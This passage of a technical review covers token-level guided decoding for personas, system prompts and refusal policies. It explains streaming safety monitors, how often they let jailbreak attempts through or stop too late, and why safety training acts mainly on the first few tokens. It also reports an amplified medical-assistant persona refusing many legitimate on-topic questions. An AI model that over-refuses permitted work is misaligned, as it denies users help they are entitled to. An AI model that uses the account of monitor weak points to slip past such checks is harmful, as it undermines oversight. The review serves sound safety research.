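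Ordinary language models already carry some information about length. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) used activity in Llama-2-7B's second layer to predict almost perfectly how many tokens the model had written. This is not very surprising, since a model's input includes each token's position. More tellingly, they made summaries shorter or longer by multiplying the activity of a few units by positive or negative numbers, although shortening worked only when the prompt gave detailed length information.

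The remaining length is harder to estimate, because the model hasn't written that text yet. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) predicts it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. On GSM8K solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's average error was 37 tokens, compared with 70 for always guessing the median. A probe that used only the prompt to predict the total length had an average error of 42 tokens. Repeated solutions to the same problem differed from their typical length by 30 to 35 tokens, so no prediction from the prompt could have been much better.

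In Qwen3-4B's solutions, the probe's prediction of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. At comparable positions without the word, the prediction fell by 0.7 tokens. But the probe may only have learned to associate "Wait" with long solutions. Merzouk and colleagues found stronger evidence by changing the activity in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the probe's direction made the model's solutions longer, and subtracting it made them shorter.

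## How well can personas and system prompts be enforced token by token?

Token-level guidance can make a model follow a persona or system prompt more closely than prompting alone. The simplest method needs no training and compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction. But this comparison measures whether a response sounds as if the model had received the instruction, which can differ from whether the response complies. Methods that guide one response at a time also aren't designed to stop a persona from fading over a long conversation.

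### Why personas are hard to score

A program can count words, but it has no similar way to track how well a model stays in character as a lighthouse keeper. Most tokens, such as "the" and "and", would fit anyone's reply. Suppose 90 of a reply's first 100 words suit a modern speaker as well as a keeper in 1890, and the keeper is 1.5 times as likely as the modern speaker to use each of the other ten. Together, those ten words favour the keeper by a factor of about 58 (1.5 to the power of 10). If the keeper is 100 times less likely than the modern speaker to mention a phone, a single mention of one outweighs the evidence from all ten words.

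A persona also has several parts. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) rate knowledge, style and in-character consistency separately in *Persistent Personas?*. The keeper could speak in perfect dialect and still be wrong about how the lamp works. Some failures show only across several replies. If the keeper mentions a wife and three replies later claims never to have married, each reply could be in character on its own.

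### A signal that needs no training

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the model receives an instruction, and someone who sees only the response has to guess the result. By Bayes' rule, each new token t changes the odds that the instruction was present:

odds after t = odds before t × p(t | s, instruction) / p(t | s, no instruction)

Taking logarithms gives the contrastive signal, which is the token's log probability with the instruction minus its log probability without it. This difference is how much the token changes the log odds that the instruction was present. A program can compute it by running the same model twice. The table uses invented numbers for the next token after "when the fog comes in I" and starts from even odds.

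| Next token | With persona prompt | Without it | Signal | Chance that the prompt was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 42% |
| sound | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 75% |
| light | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 50% |

DPO's token rewards have the same form, with a retrained model in place of the prompted one. Adding the signal once to the unprompted model's log probabilities simply gives the prompted model, so guidance has to add more of it:

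q(t | s) ∝ p(t | s, instruction) × [p(t | s, instruction) / p(t | s, no instruction)]^α

With α = 0, this is ordinary prompting. With α = 1, the probability of "sound" rises from 0.30 to 0.62.

The amplified rule doesn't exactly match guidance by the same score on whole responses, because it ignores how each token affects later ones. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, with or without the instruction. After A, the instruction raises the probability of a period word from 0.5 to 0.9, and after B it changes nothing. The rule with α = 1 still chooses A half of the time, while exact guidance by the amplified whole-response score would choose it 62 percent of the time.

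### Sounding instructed and complying

*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023), an early use of this signal, adds a multiple of it to the unprompted model's log probabilities. A multiple of 1 is ordinary prompting, 2 doubles the effect of the instruction, and −1 steers the model away from the instruction.

Tests of PREADD show why steering away from a prompt can be necessary. Telling OPT-6.7B, a model not trained to follow instructions, that the text to come contained no stereotypes, threats or profanity made its continuations more toxic. Perhaps text that mentions profanity, even to rule it out, tends to appear near profanity. Amplifying this instruction would probably have made the problem worse. PREADD instead uses a prompt that describes the text as toxic and multiplies the prompt's effect by −1. For film reviews, where the aim was to reverse the sentiment of the opening, the prompt describes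 the desired sentiment and its effect is multiplied by 2.

| Measure | Model alone | Instruction in the prompt | FUDGE | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after random openings | 0.152 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| Toxicity after very toxic openings | 0.375 | 0.441 | 0.355 | 0.299 |
| Gender bias in pronouns | 0.201 | 0.254 | 0.201 | 0.157 |
| Positive review turned negative | 16.8% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 63.1% |
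| Negative review turned positive | 14.1% | 36.5% | 55.1% | 62.4% |

Lower numbers are better in the first three rows. Human raters also found toxicity less often in PREADD's continuations of the very toxic openings (44 percent) than in the model's own (56 percent). They rated slightly fewer of PREADD's continuations as fluent. The text tended to become incoherent with multiples beyond about 2.5 in either direction, because the rule can greatly raise the probability of nonsensical tokens.

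Newer models usually understand "do not", but strong amplification can still turn a persona into a caricature. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrast a developer's system prompt with a default one such as "You are a helpful assistant". They asked Qwen-2.5-14B to solve school mathematics problems as a student who struggles with the subject. It solved 91 percent with ordinary prompting and 11 percent with α = 2. The benchmark treats lower accuracy as better, so it can't distinguish a believable weak student from one who gets almost everything wrong. When the prompt described a strong student, accuracy also fell, from 92.5 to 75.5 percent, although the amplified text may have sounded more like a strong student.

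The results for Llama-3.1-8B show that the best strength depends on the task. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. In the off-topic test, the model is given a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and questions inside and outside that role.

| Result, in percent | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict accuracy | 71.8 | 80.3 | 76.7 |
| Off-topic questions refused | 17.9 | 60.6 | 80.7 |
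| On-topic questions accepted | 98.9 | 72.5 | 43.9 |
| Problems solved as a strong student | 83.5 | 75.5 | 65.5 |
| Problems solved as a weak student | 43.0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models, although one passage of the paper describes it as stable. A medical assistant that refuses more than half of its medical questions isn't following its prompt, even if it sounds like a cautious specialist when it refuses.

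A more specific contrast helps. Dong and colleagues replaced the default prompt with one describing an overly helpful assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. With α = 3, Llama-3.1-8B refused 63 percent of off-topic questions and accepted 96 percent of on-topic ones. But it refused only 5 percent of off-topic questions written to trick it, whereas it refused 30 percent with the default contrast at α = 2. *PromptCD* (2026) also pairs a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it.

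The contrast may help less once a model has had suitable training. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the contrast consistently helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but brought little or no improvement after they trained the model with DPO on about 30,000 preference pairs, many of them about following system prompts.

### How SyRuP learns what a system prompt asks for

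*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) combines the contrastive signal with a learned one. It leaves the base model unchanged and adds a small network, the reward head, that scores candidate tokens against the system prompt.

As a language model reads text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, known as a hidden state. The reward head stores the hidden states of the system prompt in a separate memory. At each step, it compares the latest hidden state of the conversation with this memory and gathers information from the parts that match best, a mechanism called cross-attention. When the keeper starts describing a tool, for example, the head might draw mainly on the part of the prompt that sets the year as 1890. It combines this information with the current hidden state into a new list of numbers, z. The score for candidate t is

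r(t) = z · e(t)

where e(t) is the list that the base model itself uses to calculate the probability of t. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

The head learns from about 65,000 preference pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, but the rejected one follows a different system prompt. Because the rejected response can be a good answer to the wrong instructions, the head must learn more than general quality. A response's score is the average of its token scores, and training uses the usual loss for preference pairs.

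As with GenARM, judgments of whole responses don't determine how much each token contributed. Averaging also dilutes isolated mistakes. In a 300-token reply, the token "phone" would have to score 30 points below an ordinary token to lower the average by 0.1.

During generation, the program considers the base model's ten most probable tokens and chooses the one with the highest total:

ℓ(t) + 0.05 × r(t) + 2 × [ℓ(t) − ℓ_neutral(t)]

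Here ℓ(t) is the base model's log probability with the system prompt, up to a constant shared by all candidates, and ℓ_neutral(t) is the same quantity with a neutral prompt.

### Results for SyRuP

The main test, Multifaceted-Bench, has 921 requests with detailed system prompts about style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o mini graded the responses from 1 to 5, using a separate rubric for each system prompt. OPAD, one of the methods compared, uses only the contrast between the model's outputs with and without the prompt.

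| Base model | Alone | OPAD | GenARM | SyRuP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.25 | 3.51 | 3.74 | 3.95 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.81 | 3.95 | 4.08 | 4.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.91 | 4.11 | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.46 | 4.52 |

SyRuP gained 0.70 points over the smallest model and only 0.16 over the largest, which already scored well. The benchmark and the training pairs also come from the same family of data. In a blind comparison, people preferred SyRuP to GenARM in 70 percent of the judgments that weren't ties. The AI judge had already preferred SyRuP in all 40 of the pairs they compared, so this result only confirms some of the judge's verdicts.

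A further test suggests that much of the gain isn't specific to the system prompt. Kim and colleagues regraded each response using rubrics for other system prompts that had been paired with the same request. SyRuP's score fell from 3.95 to 3.58, and the base model's from 3.25 to 3.12. SyRuP's larger drop shows that it followed the prompts it was given more closely than the base model did. But it still led by 0.46 points under the wrong rubrics, about two thirds of its original lead. Some of that remaining lead may come from overlap between the rubrics, and some from responses that the judge would prefer under almost any instructions.

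Both signals contribute to the result. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the learned scores alone reached 3.43 and the contrast alone 3.68. The two signals ranked candidate tokens with almost no correlation, which is odd for two measures of the same thing and suggests that at least one is noisy for individual tokens. The learned scores also need a low weight. With the contrast still applied, raising that weight from 0.05 to 0.5 reduced the score on held-out requests from 3.96 to 2.15, well below the unguided model's score.

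On IFEval, SyRuP improved on all three base models tested, raising the smallest model's score from 31.5 to 41.2 percent. Its differences from GenARM, OPAD and another search method were all small enough to be due to chance. SyRuP's advantage was clearer on IHEval, a test in which the user's instructions sometimes conflict with the system prompt. In conversations with such conflicts, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied 6.5 percent of the time on its own, 9.6 percent with GenARM and 25.0 percent with SyRuP.

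SyRuP takes 2.18 times as long per token as the base model, compared with 2.80 times for GenARM. Almost all of the extra time comes from running the base model a second time. The reward head alone adds about 4 percent.

### TRACE and classifiers that score words separately

Unlike SyRuP's two signals, TRACE explicitly estimates how the rest of the response will go. Like Ctrl-G, it does this by using a hidden Markov model as a simple approximation of the language model. Ctrl-G needs a rule that an automaton can check. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces that rule with a classifier that gives each token in the vocabulary a weight between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to estimate the probability that the text has a given attribute.

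This product makes the average over all continuations easy to compute. The hidden Markov model's backward calculation can multiply in the weights one token at a time, so the program never has to list the continuations. The expected attribute probability, which is TRACE's estimate of the prefix value, is

V(s + t) = (product of the weights in s) × w(t) × (average product of the weights still to come)

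The first factor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose "phone" has a weight of 0.1 and "lamp" a weight of 1, and the words that tend to follow them have average products of 0.3 and 0.6. Their values are then in the ratio 0.03 to 0.6, so the program multiplies the odds of "lamp" over "phone" by 20. The weights of the two words contribute a factor of 10, and the words that tend to follow them contribute a factor of 2.

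Adding a persona requires only a new set of classifier weights. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for 76 characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs each. Training took about three seconds per character, after roughly 20 hours of one-off work on the hidden Markov model for GPT2-large. Guided generation took about 10 percent longer than unguided generation.

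With GPT2-large, TRACE scored higher than a role instruction in the prompt for the vast majority of the characters. But the same classifiers that steered the text also scored it, so the higher scores are little evidence that a reader would recognise the character. In one sample, Gemma-2B with TRACE was asked how Thor defines freedom and described Loki, the son of Odin, in the third person. The vocabulary fits Thor, but the answer reads like an encyclopedia entry.

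A product of separate weights can't represent word order or context. "I own a phone" and "I never saw a phone" get the same penalty for "phone", although only the first contradicts the persona. The classifier also can't detect that the keeper has changed age halfway through. Because no weight exceeds 1, a token can never raise a score that earlier tokens have lowered. A hundred tokens with a weight of 0.99 each bring the score down to 0.37.

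Weng and colleagues measured this limitation for toxicity. Their token-by-token classifier had a cross-entropy loss of 0.386 against the reference scores, compared with 0.007 for a neural network. TRACE still reduced GPT2-large's average worst-case toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187, while FUDGE, using a neural classifier, reduced it to 0.302. Looking ahead can evidently make up for a crude classifier when individual words reveal much of the attribute, but personas probably depend more on how the words fit together.

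### Persona drift over long conversations

A persona can fade in later replies even if the first reply follows it perfectly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues that found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters over more than 100 rounds. Some conversations interviewed the character, and others asked for practical help, such as recipes and travel plans. Knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and did so faster in the practical conversations. Even the longest conversations fitted well within the models' context limits.

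The models gradually returned from their assigned characters to their default behaviour. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the default model's had fallen by 41 percent. Larger models drifted less, but still significantly. Drift also had some benefits, as the models refused more harmful requests once they sounded less like the character.

The default persona can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in three models' internal activity that separates their usual assistant behaviour from other roles. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end of this direction when helping with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the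 variation in a response's position along this direction, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous response. So this drift may depend more on the user's latest message than on the length of the conversation.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, changes the model's internal activations instead of its token probabilities. Whenever activity along this direction falls below a normal level, the program raises it to that level. This reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60 percent, without lowering performance on four tests of ability. But the method preserves the default assistant persona, so it would probably pull a model playing a lighthouse keeper back towards that default.

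Guidance within one response misses several parts of this problem. TRACE's token weights can't compare a reply with what the keeper claimed earlier. The contrastive signal uses the whole conversation, but both runs of the model are conditioned on the same earlier replies. If those replies are in character, the run without the persona prompt will tend to imitate them, so the difference between the runs may shrink. An exact signal for the whole conversation would also have to average over what the user might write next, which the base model's continuations of a reply don't include.

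Small improvements in single replies may not be enough to keep a model consistent through a conversation. If a model has an independent 95 percent chance of staying in character in each reply, it has only a 36 percent chance of doing so for 20 replies in a row. On SysBench, a Chinese test of how well models follow system prompts in conversations, SyRuP raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on individual instances from 12.4 to 14.8 percent but lowered its session success rate, which depends on unbroken runs of successful turns, from 6.8 to 4.4 percent.

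Training on whole conversations addresses drift more directly. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates public meetings, fine-tuning reduced the average change in how recognisable speakers were between early and late turns from 0.128 to 0.080. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning over several turns kept models closer to their initial persona than supervised training did. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift without disturbing the conversation. Before each turn, it asks the same questions about the persona in a separate copy of the conversation and compares the answers with those from the start.

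## How well can refusal policies be enforced token by token?

Monitors that read a response as the model writes it can stop most harmful responses early without interrupting many harmless ones. But they work by ending the text, and much less is known about using their scores to choose the next token. A refusal policy involves two decisions. The first is whether to decline, which depends mostly on the request and is largely settled by the first few words of the response. The second is whether the text has become harmful. This has to be decided again at each token, and the text so far is often enough to decide it.

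### Whether to decline

A classifier can catch many harmful exchanges from the request alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system in which language models use a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content, to write training examples for two classifiers. One reads the request and the other reads the response. On a sample of prompts that testers had written to get past the safeguards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave detailed harmful answers about 14 percent of the time with its safety training alone. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the response classifier reduced it further to 0.5 percent. But this early version also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so some of the reduction probably came from refusing anything that looked suspicious.

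If a score for deciding whether to refuse measured only harm, refusing would be the safest response to every request, so the score also has to count needless refusals as failures. The exact guidance signal keeps the bias toward refusal small for ordinary requests. If 1 percent of the model's responses to a request are harmful, guidance makes a refusal only 1.01 times as likely (1/0.99), compared with twice as likely if half are harmful.

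### Why safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens

Refusals tend to start the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

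They then forced such openings on models without safety training. Llama-2-7B responded harmfully to 68.6 percent of the instructions on its own, but to 2.1 percent when its response had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.

These percentages are estimates of prefix values. Averaged over the instructions, Llama's chance of a harmless response rises from 0.314 at the start to 0.979 after the opening phrase. The exact signals for a harmless response add up to ln(1/0.314), or 1.16, and the opening phrase accounts for 1.14 of that. So in a refusal, the exact signal is also concentrated in the first few words.

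Safety training differs from the exact signal when a response has an unusual opening. Exact guidance would keep favouring harmless endings for as long as any remained possible. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between models with and without safety training at each token of harmful answers, and found it much higher in the first few tokens than later. Safety training had changed how the models open a response far more than how they continue after an unusual opening.

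Qi and colleagues blame the training data. People rarely write examples in which a response starts harmfully and then refuses, and a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom generates such a response for reinforcement learning to correct. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add that once a refusal has begun, the model can continue it even before safety training, so there is little left to learn. When training raises the log probability of a token with probability p, the gradient on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A first token with a probability of 0.1 gets a gradient 45 times as large as a later token with a probability of 0.98. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token in a given refusal rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. That fits a smaller gradient on later tokens,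 but not the nearly vanishing one in the paper's proof.

Later training methods affect tokens further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reordered the training examples, which raised a measure of how strongly models suppress unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still intervenes early, but makes the model write down an assessment and a decision before it replies. Overwriting that decision could make the reply safer or less safe, which is good evidence that the reply depends on it.

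### One label per response, one score per token

Once the model has started to answer, a monitor needs a score at every token. Sharma and colleagues had only one label for each training response, harmful or harmless. Their response classifier is a language model with a value head, a small added layer that turns the hidden state at each token into a number z. The predicted probability that the full response is harmful is σ(z). Training starts by giving every token the label of the whole response, y, and minimises

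λ × (next-token prediction loss) + Σ (log loss between y and σ(z))

where the sum runs over all tokens. The first term keeps the classifier close to ordinary language modelling, with a weight of λ. The second is the loss that future discriminators use, so its ideal solution is the chance that the response will turn out harmful.

Training then gradually replaces each token's score with the running maximum, the highest score so far:

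score at token t = (1 − ω) × σ(z at t) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training because only the highest score determines whether a response gets through. The system stops a response as soon as one score passes a threshold, and it can't reverse the stop if later scores fall.

Suppose a harmless response has 300 tokens, all with a score of 0.02 except the 100th, which has a score of 0.9. If the loss uses each token's own score, it totals about 8, compared with 6 without the spike, so training does little to remove the spike. If the loss uses the running maximum, every token from the 100th onwards has a score of 0.9, and the total is about 465. Sharma and colleagues don't use the maximum from the start of training because only the highest-scoring token would then affect the weights, which can make training unstable.

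The running maximum also lowers the classifier's early scores when the outcome is still uncertain. Suppose 30 percent of the responses with a certain opening turn out harmful, the first 50 tokens don't reveal which, and the next 250 make it obvious. If the classifier scores each token separately, the best score for the opening is 0.3. With the running maximum, the harmless responses would have to keep that 0.3 to the end, so the best score for the opening falls to 0.07. The lower score suits a stopping rule, but it is no longer a prefix value and would understate the risk if a program used it to choose tokens.

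### Did the stream stop early enough?

Sharma and colleagues measured how often an improved version of the system stopped a response too late. They took 10,000 responses to automated attempts to get past the system, which blocked 96.7 percent of the attempts. When the response classifier blocked a response, they cut the text at the first token whose score passed the threshold and had a language model judge what a user would have seen. The language model judged 117 of these truncated responses harmful, so the system stopped too late in 1.17 percent of all attempts.

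The rate must have been higher among responses that the response classifier stopped, because the 10,000 attempts include some that the request classifier blocked before any text appeared. Another 3.3 percent of attempts got past both classifiers. Timing also depends on the surrounding software. In earlier human testing, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a response.

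On 5,000 ordinary conversations, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

### The 2026 version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, because some responses look harmless without the request. This worked better but used 50 percent more computation. To reduce that, they put a linear probe in front of the classifier, which reads the protected model's internal activity at each token. They estimate that a probe needs about 380,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to the larger classifier. The score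 for those exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score and the classifier's.

Training smooths the probe's scores by averaging z over the latest 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a z of −3 and one has a z of 6, the average gives a harm probability of 0.08, while the last of these values alone would give 0.998. Smoothing also delays detection. If z jumps from −3 to 3 when harmful text begins, the average takes eight tokens to reach a probability of 0.5. In use, the system replaces this average with one that gives older tokens gradually less weight, because that requires storing only one number.

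The training loss gives each token a weight proportional to exp(z), where z is now the smoothed score. A token with a z of −4 gets about 1/400 of the weight of one with a z of 2. Cunningham and colleagues justify this with the example of two responses that share a harmless opening, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary log loss would push the score of the opening towards 0.5. With the new weights, the probe can give the opening a low score in both responses while adding little to the loss, but a confident false alarm in a harmless response adds a lot.

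But 0.5 is the right score if the probe is predicting how the response will end, and a program that steers the next token needs that prediction. The new loss instead trains the probe to detect harm that is already there. *Kelp* (2025), another monitor trained on labels for whole responses, builds in a similar assumption by pushing the scores of the first few tokens towards harmless and those of the last few towards the label.

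Generated tokens may not be the best place to look for harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's hidden states separate harmful from harmless text much better at an inserted marker for the assistant's turn than at generated tokens. The 2026 probe nevertheless performed nearly as well as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, perhaps because it uses every layer and combines evidence from many tokens.

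The table compares four designs. Computation is relative to the older design, and a serious failure is a method that got past the safeguards on most of the test questions.

| Design | Computation | Refusals in real traffic | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Whole-exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
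| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 2025 rate of 0.38 percent, but their own figure for the older design is 0.073 percent, so refusals may have fallen by much less than the comparison suggests. The last failure figure is based on one case in about 198,000 attempts. The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

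All these designs either let a response continue or stop it. Cunningham and colleagues mention building the classifier's signals into token sampling only as future work.

### Counting flagged tokens

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained their streaming content monitor on labels for individual tokens. They built a dataset of 29,000 responses and had a language model label each sentence. They then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful, but not words such as "the" and "of". This method is crude because it also labels a harmless noun as harmful if it appears in a harmful sentence.

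The monitor learns to judge the whole response as well, and an extra loss keeps the two judgments consistent:

−ln(1 − h + h × m)

Here h is the predicted probability that the whole response is harmful, and m is the highest score of any token. If h is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the loss is 1.66. If m rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. With a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor, removing this loss lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 97.9 to 92.5.

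Under the delay-k rule, the system stops a response once the monitor has flagged k tokens. A larger k causes fewer false alarms but more misses. As k grew, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful responses that the monitor caught) fell from about 0.99 to 0.91.

These precision figures apply only to data in which 44 percent of responses are harmful. They imply that the monitor stopped about 15 percent of harmless responses at the lowest k and 1.5 percent at the highest. If only one response in 1,000 were harmful, even the stricter setting would stop about 16 harmless responses for every harmful one.

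The streaming content monitor needed to see only 18 percent of a harmful response on average before stopping it, but it may have stopped some responses too soon. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The monitor and Qwen3Guard's streaming version both tended to stop before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to overreacting to keywords. The monitor also did worse on unfamiliar data. *PGuard* (2026), a report on Alibaba's own monitor, found that the streaming content monitor had an F1 score of 0.973 on its own dataset but averaged 0.782 across eight datasets.

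### How often should an accurate score raise the alarm?

A harm probability that is calibrated and uses all the information in the prefix can raise only a limited share of false alarms. Calibrated means, for example, that 30 percent of prefixes with a score of 0.3 lead to harmful responses. Such a score, on average, neither rises nor falls as the model writes. Ville's inequality (Jean Ville, 1939) then implies that a score starting at v reaches a threshold c in at most a share v/c of responses.

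The earlier limit of 2 percent is the case where the score starts at 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. The table also uses a starting score of 0.01. At most a share 1 − c of the stopped responses are false alarms, and the last column shows this limit.

| Threshold | Stopped, at most | Stopped although harmless, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 0.11% |

The limit is the same for a response of 50 tokens or 50,000 because it applies to the highest score the response ever reaches. A developer can also use the limit to test whether the scores are calibrated. If the score averages 0.01 at the start but the monitor stops 5 percent of responses at a threshold of 0.5, the scores can't be calibrated.

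A higher threshold makes such a monitor stop harmful responses later, when the user may have read more. It doesn't make the monitor miss more of them, provided the harm is unmistakable by the end, because their scores then all reach 1. The starting score also connects the decision to stop a response partway with the decision to decline a request at the outset. If a request already gives a score of 0.6, the system can decline before the model writes anything.

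### Why noisy scores cause more false alarms

Ville's inequality doesn't limit false alarms when the score jumps at random. Suppose each check of a harmless response has an independent 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. A monitor that checks only the finished response would block 0.1 percent of harmless responses, while one that checks at each of 500 tokens would block 39 percent. To keep that figure at 0.05 percent, the false alarm rate per check would have to be about one in a million.

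Requiring three flagged tokens reduces the chance of a false alarm from 39 percent to 1.4 percent. However, the delay-k rule counts every flag since the start of the response, so in a 5,000-token response, the same error rate would cause a false alarm 88 percent of the time. Counting only recent flags would avoid most of these false alarms. Real errors are also not independent, because neighbouring prefixes are almost identical and an unusual phrase can cause several wrong flags in a row. This clustering leads to fewer false alarms overall than in this example, but it also makes waiting for more flags less effective.

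In Li and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter detector trained on whole responses correctly passed 93.3 percent of harmless responses when it classified each one once, at the end, but only 63.2 percent when it classified every prefix, even with a well-chosen k. Noise is only part of the explanation, because the detector also had no unfinished text in its training data. The streaming content monitor, which was trained on unfinished text, passed 97.7 percent.

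Checking less often also helps. *PGuard* uses one score every ten tokens to evaluate its classification, and *SentGuard* (2026) judges the text sentence by sentence. On five sets of unsafe responses, stopping generation this way saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per response, depending on the set, compared with letting the model finish.

False alarms are still common when a policy is broad. *PGuard* covers 29 categories of risk and stopped 2.3 to 2.8 percent of responses in ordinary text traffic, about 50 times the rate of Anthropic's much narrower system. When it detected an unsafe response, it did so within the first tenth of the tokens 86.3 percent of the time. Some of these early flags may reflect the request more than the response, because *PGuard* uses the internal activity of a model that has already processed the request.

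### Quotations, warnings and reversed endings

A response might begin "I know where you live, and I will be waiting" and only then add "read the note that the jury saw". Because the threat comes before the words that mark it as a quotation, a monitor that sees only the response can't tell it from a real one. A monitor that also sees the request can judge which is more likely. If the user asked for a summary of a trial, the chance of a real threat might be one in 1,000 before the response begins. Words that are 50 times as likely in a real threat as in a summary would raise that chance to only 5 percent. If the request had instead made the chance one in five, the same words would raise it to 93 percent.

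A monitor that checks each token can stop harmless text, because a warning may have to name the danger it warns about. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, give the example of a monitor that stops at the word "overdose" in a discussion of how to prevent one. In their method, a flagged token starts a second check, which predicts a summary of the coming text and reasons about the response as a whole. The system stops the response only if both checks classify it as unsafe. On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, the second check reduced needless refusals from 28.7 to 7.2 percent, while the success rate of attempts to get past the monitor rose only from 12.0 to 12.5 percent. A larger monitor without the second check needlessly refused 11.4 percent of harmless requests but let 24.0 percent of attempts through. The second check runs while the model keeps writing, so more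 harmful text could appear before the system stops the response.

A response can turn from harmless to harmful, or the reverse. Li and colleagues describe one that calls poaching illegal and damaging, then continues with "However" and instructions for people determined to do it anyway. Nothing harmful has appeared by "However", but the predicted risk of harm should already be higher. Suppose the model gives "However" a probability of 0.2, and 80 percent of the continuations after it are harmful, compared with 5 percent after any other token. Exact guidance would lower the probability of "However" to 0.05.

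Stopping early can also cause harm. If a monitor stops the sentence "Doubling the dose is the fastest way to recover, according to a myth that puts people in hospital every year" at the comma, the user sees the myth without the correction. Holding back each sentence until the monitor has checked it would solve this, but would add a short delay.

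## How do early scores mislead decoding, and what limits the damage?

Guided decoding acts on a new score at every token, so errors that are negligible at one token can add up over a long response. Scores can also arrive too late, favour openings that lead to poor responses, or contain flaws that strong guidance exploits. To limit the damage, a program can score longer pieces of text, write several drafts at once, or delete tokens already written. All of these take extra computation, and none helps when the scores contain no information about which continuation will succeed.

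### A 10 percent error at every token

Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the rule forbids c. After a prefix without a c, the exact prefix value is 2/3 raised to the power of the number of letters left. This value is the same whether the latest letter is a or b, so exact guidance writes each half the time. Suppose a scorer's only error is to multiply the value by 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a. With ε = 0.1, the guided program writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4 percent, at every position.

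The table shows how far this moves the output from the exact distribution, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Length | Average number of a's, exact | Average number of a's, guided | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 0.55 |
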